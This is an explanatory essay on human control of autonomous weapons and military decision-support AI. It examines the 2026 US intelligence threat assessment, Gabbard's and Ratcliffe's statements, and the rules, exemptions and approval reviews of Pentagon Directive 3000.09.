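# Human control of autonomous weapons and military AI: US intelligence assessments and other governments' positions

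## Autonomous weapons, AI in military decisions, and the annual threat assessment

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Military AI is a much wider field. Armed forces use it mostly for tasks other than firing weapons, such as sorting intelligence, suggesting targets, planning flights, designing equipment and defending computer networks. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of this people must control, and at what point. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, together called the Intelligence Community (IC), and publishes their yearly public report to Congress. In the March 2026 report, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the agencies touched on this question, calling it essential that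 humans keep control of AI machines and of the uses of AI.

### Weapons that select targets, and software that suggests them

Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US military uses the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

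Those definitions depend on target selection, which means identifying the particular object or group of objects to attack. A weapon that selects targets itself after activation is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The department calls weapons with this oversight "operator-supervised". If an operator selects the target and the weapon attacks only that target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however much of the tracking, timing and steering it handles. An example is a homing missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has chosen. An operator who selects a group must select a specific one, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a weapon that looks for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous.

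The directive's wording may soon change. A June 2026 presidential memorandum orders an update, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets or threats for a person who then decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions. The software takes in data of every kind, from sensor reports to social media, and organizes it in one place. It generates findings suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the common picture with other units, and connects directly to existing military systems so nobody has to retype anything. For the officer in charge of a corps's artillery and missiles, the software could list likely threats, rank them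 by priority and suggest which unit should fire. Once the officer agrees, it can draft and send the order.

Decision-support software does not fire weapons, but it can strongly influence who is killed. An officer working down a ranked list of targets sees the top building first, with the label the software gave it. If no data feed recorded the school next door, the officer may never learn of it. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) noted that errors in selecting and validating targets, the stage at which this software is used, can cause horrific civilian casualties. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

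The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that it was using AI tools to manage the data for its strikes on Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the strikes hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It is not clear from that article how many of those targets software had first proposed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".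 That could be true however much the software had narrowed the choice beforehand.

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so most decision-support software falls outside it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### The steps of an attack

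For targets that turn up too late for the regular plan, US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* explains. It began almost as a slogan in October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that within a few decades US forces would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

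In the American list of steps, a person or machine detects an object, works out where and what it is, follows it, decides whether and how to attack it, strikes, and checks the result. Identification has no step of its own, which has caused some friction among allies. Italy attached a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine on this point, placing positive identification of such targets in the "fix" step. Attacks planned in advance raise the same questions but give staffs more time to answer them. In both cases, targeting is a command function that requires a commander's oversight, according to an edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that the service has since revised.

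A hypothetical case shows who decides what. An enemy air-defense radar is somewhere in a valley, and a commander wants it disabled before friendly aircraft pass. The unit has a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. This one carries a camera, a receiver for radar signals and a library of known signals for comparison.

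In every version of the case, the commander decides to launch and sets the munition's search area, maximum time in the air and target radar type. The versions differ in how much control a person has after launch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop it.

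| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The receiver picks up a signal and the software alerts the operator | The receiver picks up a signal and the software alerts the operator | The receiver picks up a signal; no person learns of it |
| Fix | The software proposes a match; the operator studies the camera image and decides what the object is | The software settles on a match; the operator can look at the image and disagree | The software settles on a match, using a threshold that its designers chose |
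| Track | If the radar goes silent, the operator decides whether to wait or search elsewhere | The software applies a preset rule, which the operator can overrule | The software applies a preset rule |
| Target | The operator decides whether to attack this radar | The software selects the radar and starts a countdown of, say, ten seconds; the operator decides only whether to stop it | The software selects the radar |
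| Engage | The munition dives; the operator can break off the attack while the radio link holds | The munition dives; the operator can break off the attack while the radio link holds | The munition dives; no one can break off the attack |
| Assess | Staff judge the damage from the last images and other sensors, and the commander decides whether to strike again | Staff judge the damage from the last images and other sensors, and the commander decides whether to strike again | Staff must first discover from other sensors that an attack took place |

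The arrangement in the middle column is the most fragile because it depends on a working radio link and on an operator who can take in the image within ten seconds. If the enemy jams the link, the munition continues without the operator's control, unless its designers made it turn away when it loses contact.

The US military has had weapons of this middle kind since at least the 1980s, when it fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that these systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch on that mode. As an example of a weapon with nobody in the loop, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman described to Task & Purpose reporter Jeff Schogol one that fires when an AI-enabled sensor detects movement.

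The two sets of terms only partly overlap. Under the Department of Defense definitions, the munition with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous because the operator selects the individual radar. The other two versions are autonomous, even though the commander specified one type of radar, because a type is not a specific target. A munition would also count as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the individual radar before launch, and timed and aimed the flight so that the seeker would probably encounter nothing else, even if nobody approved the strike in the final minutes.

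### Four points at which people can exercise control

A person can affect what the munition hits at the moment of attack and at other times. Suppose the valley also contains a civilian airport whose air-traffic radar gives off a signal much like the military one.

Engineers and testers can exercise control first, when the weapon is designed. They can require a closer match before the software accepts a signal, and they can test the munition against civilian radars. The directive includes a design rule that a weapon must break off or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Controls set at the design stage apply to every copy of the weapon, but designers cannot foresee every place where it will be used.

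At deployment, the commander knows, or should know, this particular valley. The commander can exclude the airport from the search box, shorten the flight, or decide that the munition is the wrong weapon for the place. But this knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the munition stays up and the larger the box, because civilians and mobile radars move.

At the moment of attack, an operator can see a control tower in the camera image and refuse to strike it. This is the only time a person looks at the actual object, but it is also the stage most exposed to jamming, haste and automation bias.

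Accountability comes after the fact, when investigators can establish what the engineers, the commander and the operator each did, and superiors can punish them or change the rules. It does not help the people at the airport, but it may make the next commander more careful if the munition or its control station kept records. The June 2026 memorandum relies partly on this form of control. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations.

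Much of the international dispute is about whether careful design and deployment can make up for the absence of a person at the moment of attack. Under the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", they can, and a person does not have to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the Defense Department's policy. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control", under which a person understands the attack, limits it and can stop it. A munition with nobody in the loop might meet the US standard if its designers and commander had done their work well, but it would fail the stricter one because no one can call it back.

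### The Annual Threat Assessment

The intelligence agencies raised human control in a report that the law requires them to produce each year. Congress created this requirement in December 2020, in section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual reports on worldwide threats*, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence and armed services committees an assessment of worldwide threats to US national security by the first Monday of February each year. The 2026 edition draws on information up to 14 March, so it missed the deadline by more than five weeks. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex only where sources and methods need protection. The director must also testify about it in open session if the committees ask, according to the text of the law in FindLaw's *Annual reports on worldwide threats*.

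The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, prepared the 2026 edition with all the agencies and other parts of the government, so it presents a joint view. It covers AI in about a page. The agencies say they focus on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", though they also project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The edition does not provide a long-range forecast of autonomous warfare.

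Some of the report's ordinary-looking words have official meanings. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind all the agencies, tie terms of likelihood to ranges of probability:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
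| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

When the agencies write that official crossings on the US–Mexico border "probably" remain the main way in for illicit drugs, they allow for a fair chance of being wrong. They allow for only a very small chance when they write that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their operations. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

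Reading the percentages too literally would be a mistake. The standards strongly discourage mixing the two sets of terms, yet the 2026 assessment uses "probably" from one and "almost certainly" from the other throughout. The meanings have also drifted. *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA essay in which the analyst Sherman Kent argued for fixed terms, used "almost certainly" for odds of about 90 percent. A former analyst recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he had written and edited used the official framework.

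The standards exist because of two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, these led Congress to require checks on the quality of analysis, including on how analysts express uncertainty. One resulting rule requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and analysts may not shape an assessment to advocate a policy. The reason is that an analyst who has argued for a policy has a stake in the facts that support it, and officials who prefer another policy have a reason to discount everything the analyst tells them. An ombuds office at ODNI hears complaints about bias and politicization.

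Under the same standards, however, analysts should address the implications of their findings and the factors that affect opportunities for action. An analyst may write that an adversary will probably field a certain weapon within a year, and that export controls would delay it. Elected officials and the people they appoint decide whether to impose the controls. The sentence on human control of AI fits this division of labor poorly because it states what ought to happen and contains no term of likelihood.

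## The intelligence agencies' view: AI autonomy is a risk that people must control

The AI section of the 2026 assessment takes up about a page (pages 12–13) in a chapter on technology that also covers quantum computing. Most of it is about what AI can do and which countries lead in it. Two sentences call for human control, and their exact wording matters because the agencies wrote little else on the subject.

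The agencies say little about how AI has been used in war. According to ODNI, armed forces in recent conflicts have used AI to influence targeting and streamline decisions, which marks a "significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". The agencies name neither the conflicts nor the armed forces. They stopped taking in new information about two weeks into the war with Iran, so the description fits American forces at least as well as any adversary's. "Influence" is also broad enough to cover both a program that sorts drone footage for an analyst and one that puts a particular building at the top of a target list.

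The agencies then say AI has "the potential" to help engineers design weapons and other systems, influence cyber operations by attackers and defenders, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. This wording was cautious even in March. The same report describes how remotely operated or autonomous weapons have spread on the battlefield in Ukraine. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also told senators about hackers who had used an AI tool for data extortion in August 2025. That case is in her prepared Senate statement, which accompanies ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), but not in the report.

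After the list, the agencies caution that "these applications" carry risks and need "careful human engineering" to mitigate the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. "These applications" seems to refer to the whole paragraph, which covers targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and the AI tools that the agencies' own analysts use to search large datasets. The advice came late for some of these. Every US combatant command already had the Maven targeting software, and it is hard to see how it could be deployed more broadly.

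Engineering is also only one stage at which people can control AI. The agencies may have meant the phrase loosely, to include training and rules. Taken literally, it means that only designers and testers exercise control, not commanders, operators or investigators.

### Control of the machines and control of their use

The more general of the two sentences comes earlier in the section, just after a remark about worldwide interest in generative AI. In it, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". People could control the machines without controlling how AI is used, or the reverse.

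Suppose the loitering munition in the valley misidentifies the airport's air-traffic radar as a military one and dives into it. The commander did not intend this, so people have lost control of the machine. Better sensors, more testing and a reliable way to call off the attack would help. If an officer instead sends a working munition to the airport on purpose, people control the machine but have failed to control how AI is used. Those technical measures would not prevent this attack. Preventing it would take laws, orders and people willing to enforce them.

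The sentence also leaves open which humans should have control. A Chinese officer with complete command of his drones would satisfy it and would still be a threat to the United States. The agencies don't assign the task to anyone, so the Pentagon, Congress, AI companies and foreign governments could each conclude that it was meant for somebody else.

Most importantly, the sentence includes no test for human control. The AI section leaves unclear whether humans "maintain control" of a munition that nobody can call back after launch. The Defense Department's standard, appropriate levels of human judgment, is also vague, but a directive supports it with definitions and design rules.

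The agencies' other judgments are easier to check. In the same report, they assess that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. That judgment specifies an actor, an action and a year, and events could prove it wrong. The AI section contains no judgment of this kind about autonomy. It also contains none of the official terms of likelihood on any subject, whereas the cyber section three pages later uses "almost certainly" in its second sentence.

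Besides recommending human control of AI, the agencies write that the country needs to keep finding and removing suspected foreign terrorists, which the government was already doing. In the foreword, they also advise against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat. Such recommendations are rare in the report, which is more than thirty pages long.

### Gabbard's statements to Congress

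Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March and to the House Intelligence Committee on 19 March. The directors of the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) joined her at both hearings. Her version of the sentence on human control was stronger than the report's.

In the text prepared for the Senate, she called it "critical" that humans remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She added that this applied "across all domains", which in military usage means on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. The written assessment does not mention such machines, and it refers to a risk of autonomy without describing what would go wrong or who would suffer.

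It is not obvious whose machines Gabbard meant. If she meant an adversary's weapons, human control would be an odd remedy, since a drone firmly under enemy control could do Americans more harm than one that strayed off course. Her sentence makes more sense if she meant machines that do something nobody intended, and those could be American. Her use of "may" also gives little indication of how likely the risk is, because the word is not one of the official terms of likelihood and applies to almost anything possible.

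Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, is a transcript of what she told the House committee at the second hearing. She said that AI adoption at scale poses "serious risks", where the Senate text has only "risks". She also left out a clause about China. The Senate text says that adoption at scale poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." The clause is awkward and may be missing a "not". Either way, the sentence means that the danger does not depend on who wins the race, which is a more interesting claim than anything in the written section.

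The House and Senate texts also differ in how often they attribute statements to the agencies. Gabbard opened in the House by saying that she was giving the agencies' assessments and not her personal opinions. She then attached the words "the IC assesses" to more than twenty statements, compared with three in the prepared Senate text. Someone had added most of these labels overnight. One is attached to the statement that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States by 2030. The sentence just before it, about human control, has no label. This is only weak evidence that the agencies had not assessed that claim, because many ordinary factual statements in the speech also lack the label.

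Both statements leave out the report's call for careful engineering before broad deployment and its remark about the benefits of American leadership in AI. The committees therefore heard a starker warning than the one in the report, with less about what to do. On cyber operations, however, Gabbard was more precise than the report, whose cyber section does not mention AI. She said that innovation in AI will "likely" accelerate cyber threats, using one of the official terms of likelihood.

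### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The agencies had written about AI in earlier editions, mostly as something that adversaries would use against the United States.

In 2024, ODNI covered AI in a section on disruptive technology, next to biotechnology. The harms it listed were "rampant deepfakes and misinformation", AI-written computer viruses, and new chemical weapons. Russia was making deepfakes and learning to fool experts with them. In a separate chapter on China, the agencies reported that the Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems. They came closest to raising a concern about control when they remarked that AI and biotechnology were spreading too fast for companies and governments to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics.

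The 2025 edition has no AI section and does not call for human control. ODNI arranged that report by perpetrator, first criminals and terrorists and then hostile states, so AI appears only where China or Russia was using it. China was pursuing "intelligent weapons", and its military "probably" planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate personas and support attack networks. Russia was using deepfakes to spread misinformation and had demonstrated AI antidrone equipment in Ukraine.

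| Edition | Where AI appears | Harms and military uses | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Section on disruptive technology; also under China | Deepfakes, misinformation, computer viruses, chemical weapons; Chinese research on target identification and autonomous systems | Only a remark on the difficulty of shaping norms |
| 2025 | Under China and Russia | Fake news, imitated personas, deepfakes; Chinese "intelligent weapons"; Russian antidrone equipment | Nothing |
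| 2026 | Its own section, with brief mentions elsewhere | Targeting, military decisions, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles | "Essential", with careful engineering before broad deployment |

In 2026, the agencies added the subject of human control, stopped saying who was doing what with AI, and dropped disinformation. The edition still presents China as a competitor for leadership in AI, but does not describe what the Chinese military is doing with the technology. The section mentions that generative AI can produce realistic video and audio, but does not mention anyone using them to deceive.

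The layout explains part of this change. A danger that has no perpetrator is hard to place in a report arranged by perpetrator, but it fits in the 2026 edition's technology chapter. The layout does not explain why AI-driven disinformation was dropped, because the 2026 edition has long passages on Russia and China where the subject could have gone. Those passages still list disinformation among Russia's tools but do not connect it to AI. A year earlier, the agencies had written that Moscow's influence activities would "almost certainly" grow in sophistication and volume. Neither the 2026 report nor Gabbard's statements explain the omission, so it is unclear whether the agencies think the danger has shrunk or chose not to discuss it.

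The 2026 assessment also gives Congress more statements of principle about AI and less intelligence than the 2025 edition, and its judgments are harder to check. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026 they wrote that China "aims to" do so. The 2025 edition also gave a probability for the Chinese military's plans for language models, a subject the 2026 edition does not discuss.

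### How high the agencies rank AI

The agencies list their "top concerns" for the United States over the coming year in the report's opening chapter, and AI is not among them. The concerns are transnational organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The report therefore does not support a headline that US intelligence considers AI a top threat, even if a word like "essential" might suggest one.

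AI also gets only about a page in the 2026 assessment, roughly as much as quantum computing, while drug traffickers, other criminals and migration together fill more than two. However, the technology chapter comes second, ahead of the chapters on military, cyber and nuclear threats. In 2024 the agencies warned that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. The 2026 assessment has no such warning, and Gabbard told both committees that its structure followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

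AI does rank high in one sense. The agencies list competition between major powers among their top concerns, and they place AI and quantum technology "at the center" of the contest for technological leadership. Judging by the number of sentences, their main worry about AI is that China might win. Two sentences cover the chance that people lose control of AI, and both use "however" to qualify a passage about how useful or popular AI has become.

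### The case for the agencies' position

The two sentences still have merit. Most threats in the assessment come from identifiable adversaries, and analysts study what leaders in Beijing or Moscow want, what they have and what they are likely to do. But a munition can mistake an airport radar for a military one without any hostile intent for a spy to discover, or any hostile government being involved. If the agencies warned only about enemies, they would miss this danger. The foreword lists strategic warning among the report's purposes, and a warning about accidents fits that purpose.

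A thousand munitions running the same program will all make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas a thousand gunners will make different mistakes and some will notice that something is wrong. A person may also know something that the program cannot represent, such as that the valley has an airport. These are reasons to keep people involved even when the software is more accurate than they are on average.

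The agencies are also right to ask, in the introduction to the technology chapter, for analysis and mitigation "from the outset", however likely accidents turn out to be. A design is easier to change when there are only ten prototypes. Once there are thousands of weapons in the field, with trained crews and battle plans that depend on them, commanders will be reluctant to give them up for repairs.

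It is defensible even that the agencies don't estimate how likely people are to keep control, because that depends largely on what the US government decides, and the agencies study foreign threats. An analyst can estimate how likely China is to field a certain drone by 2028, but can at most write that somebody should test the Pentagon's drones properly, not publish odds on whether the Pentagon will.

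The vagueness is harder to defend. One sentence had to cover missiles, malware and software that summarizes documents, so it could not be very specific. But both a supporter of banning autonomous weapons and an officer who wants to buy them could agree with every word. The agencies do rule out the position that a sufficiently good machine would need no human control, but few governments defend that position in public. The assessment supports neither side on how much control is enough or when people must exercise it. The agencies could have gone a little further without making policy, for instance by describing how control has failed so far or saying which uses worried them most. In the foreword, they offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, so they may have done this in private.

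### First-mover advantage

Directly after the sentence on human control, the agencies write that a leading role in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", and that other powers' progress is challenging it. They present the lead as a benefit and its erosion as a problem, so most readers will conclude that the government should go faster, although the agencies do not explicitly say so.

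Careful engineering before broad deployment takes time, which makes it harder to gain the advantage of moving first. An army that spends an extra year testing a drone may see a rival field one first. The agencies do not say whether speed or careful engineering should take priority.

The two aims can be compatible. The paragraphs on leadership deal mostly with research and advanced chips, and a country can lead in both without being the first to use a particular weapon in battle. A lead also allows time for caution, since a country that is two years ahead can use one of those years for testing and still be ahead. Control also has military value, because commanders will not rely for long on a weapon that attacks the wrong targets.

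These arguments depend on the lead being large and stable, and the agencies give a reason to doubt that it is. They write that America's leading position "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". If that is right, the lead helps produce the competition that threatens it, and every effort to extend it leaves less time for testing. The agencies describe a similar pattern in the section on space, where they warn that better American satellites will create a "security dilemma" for competitors and probably push them toward new weapons and riskier strategies. They do not apply the idea to AI, though it would fit there at least as well.

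The call for control is therefore weakest when a rival is about to catch up with the United States, because that is when officials have to choose between safety and speed. An official who wanted to skip the testing could find support in the same section that calls for care.

### What intelligence leaders have said since March

The CIA's leaders have since said more publicly about speed than about the risk of autonomy. In April its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described how the agency plans to use AI in its own analysis. Defense One (2026) reported that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. In the coming years, Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against the standards for analysis, and to flag trends for people to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. Within a decade, though,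 he expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", a more favorable view of autonomy than in the assessment a few weeks earlier, which described it as a risk to mitigate.

His assurance about thinking also calls for some caution, because drafting a key judgment is a large part of an analyst's thinking. Analysts weigh the evidence as they choose between "likely" and "very likely". An analyst who starts from a machine's draft has to decide whether to disagree with it instead of deciding what to write, and automation bias makes that decision harder than it looks.

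In the prepared text of his 30 June speech at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He credited the comparison to conversations with the president's security and economic advisers. But he said that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. The agency had to "move fast" and "be aggressive", and would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go".

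The assessment, to which the CIA contributed, called for careful engineering before broad deployment, not for a risk-free approach. Correcting course along the way means doing at least some of that engineering after deployment. Ratcliffe was talking about tools for intelligence officers, and an error in a draft report is usually easier to reverse than a missile launch, but the assessment's caution also covers AI in intelligence work.

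Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole CIA used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the process often took three years or longer. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year. Much of the old delay was probably unnecessary paperwork. Ratcliffe did not say how much time is now allowed for the security assessment, which is the part of the process that bears on control.

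When he did speak of losing control, he warned that a country that cannot protect its own command-and-control systems "may find your adversaries in charge". This fear differs from Gabbard's and leads to different measures. Strong encryption and better network defenses keep out foreign hackers, but they do not stop a machine from misreading its rightful owner's orders.

Near the end of the speech, Ratcliffe said that the choices of human beings "will still determine the direction we go" and that "only people can decide which path to follow". The assessment states that people must make sure they keep control, which implies that they might fail to. Ratcliffe presented human control as something that will happen anyway, and if he is right, the assessment's warning was unnecessary.

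Gabbard is no longer in office, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence on 28 July by a vote of 51 to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). In October President Trump also put him in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026). The task force is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). This work mostly aims to control how companies build and sell AI, and it is much closer to policy than anything in the March assessment.

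Clayton's two jobs are an awkward combination because intelligence analysis is supposed to stay separate from policy. The next annual assessment is due on 1 February 2027. If analysts conclude in it that people are losing control of AI, or that companies' safeguards are failing, they will be judging work that their own director leads.

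## The Pentagon's view: human judgment is required, and AI must be adopted faster

The intelligence agencies called human control essential without defining it. The Defense Department has had written rules on the subject since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revision in January 2023. President Trump has since ordered another revision, due by 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the 2023 text was still the latest in July. It remains the best guide to the rules in force.

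### The standard, testing and training

Under the directive's main rule, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" in the document. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment.

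This makes some sense, because a missile crossing open ocean and a drone flying over a market need different amounts of supervision. But officers can disagree about whether the level of human judgment is appropriate for a particular weapon, and the wording doesn't resolve such disagreements. Much of the standard's practical meaning therefore comes from the directive's other requirements.

The longest of these concern testing. The armed services must check a weapon's hardware and software, then test the whole system in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. They need "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and rarely fails. They must also show that it keeps to the time and area the commander intended. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that no critical safety feature has weakened. For weapons that use AI, they must also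 confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This is a reasonable position for a military, since no weapon is free of error. But the directive sets no fixed threshold, so the officials in charge decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

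The controls must be understandable to a trained operator. They must show the system's status, which actions the operator needs to take, and which the machine will take by itself, and they must provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and must periodically review whether commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.

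Anyone who orders or carries out an attack with these weapons must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Among other things, that law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid attacks they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. Military lawyers must also review each weapon before the department buys or modifies it.

### Which weapons need senior approval

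Most of these rules apply equally to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon usually also needs approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A department-wide working group advises them.

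Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the services must have demonstrated that operators can use the controls properly and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behavior. The weapon must go through both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it in a very different place or against different targets.

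Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
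- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons are exempt only from the extra review. The human judgment standard and the rules on testing, training and law still apply to them. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed drones or cyber tools.

Any one of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not limit how long a waiver can last. It also does not define urgency, and nearly every request can look urgent in a war. Under a waiver, the testing rules still apply, but senior officials no longer check that the services followed them.

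### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive's rules and definitions set out how to get an autonomous weapon approved and still do not include the phrase "in the loop", though people often describe the directive as a promise that a person will approve every attack. A Defense Department official described it that way in June 2026, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant only that somebody decides to launch the weapon, a sense broad enough to cover land mines.

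Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told reporters that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system and called the new text "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Supervision is also optional, because the directive defines operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the department can approve a weapon that nobody is able to stop.

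The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, come closest to requiring an off switch. Engineers must give AI systems "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This seems to rule out the munition in the valley that nobody can call back. But the principle does not require a person to do the deactivating. A munition that shuts itself down when its readings stop making sense might comply, although that would not help if it misidentified the airport's radar with high confidence.

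Some officials inside the department made the opposite mistake, according to an article in Lawfare. They read the original directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, when it was meant only to add a review. The 2023 revision was partly meant to correct this. Breaking Defense later reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart showing program managers whether they need approval, but set no major new limits on what they could develop. Human Rights Watch (2023), which objected to both versions, called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

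Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive requires senior approval or a waiver before anyone may field a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. Tan thinks the natural reading is that the military does not currently authorize any such weapon, but the text does not establish this, because the department may already have given that approval.

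### A ship's missile defense and a drone that attacks people

For example, when a dozen missiles attack a warship, its defense system in automatic mode detects them, ranks them and fires. The weapon is autonomous because the software selects the targets, but it is exempt from senior review because a sailor can stop it, the ship has a crew, the attack is sudden and the targets are equipment. If any of these conditions changes, the exemption may no longer apply. Using the same mode to attack boats in an enemy harbor would require specific approval, because that is not local defense. It is also uncertain what counts as equipment. An attacking aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside, so the exemption may allow the system to kill people who were never classed as targets.

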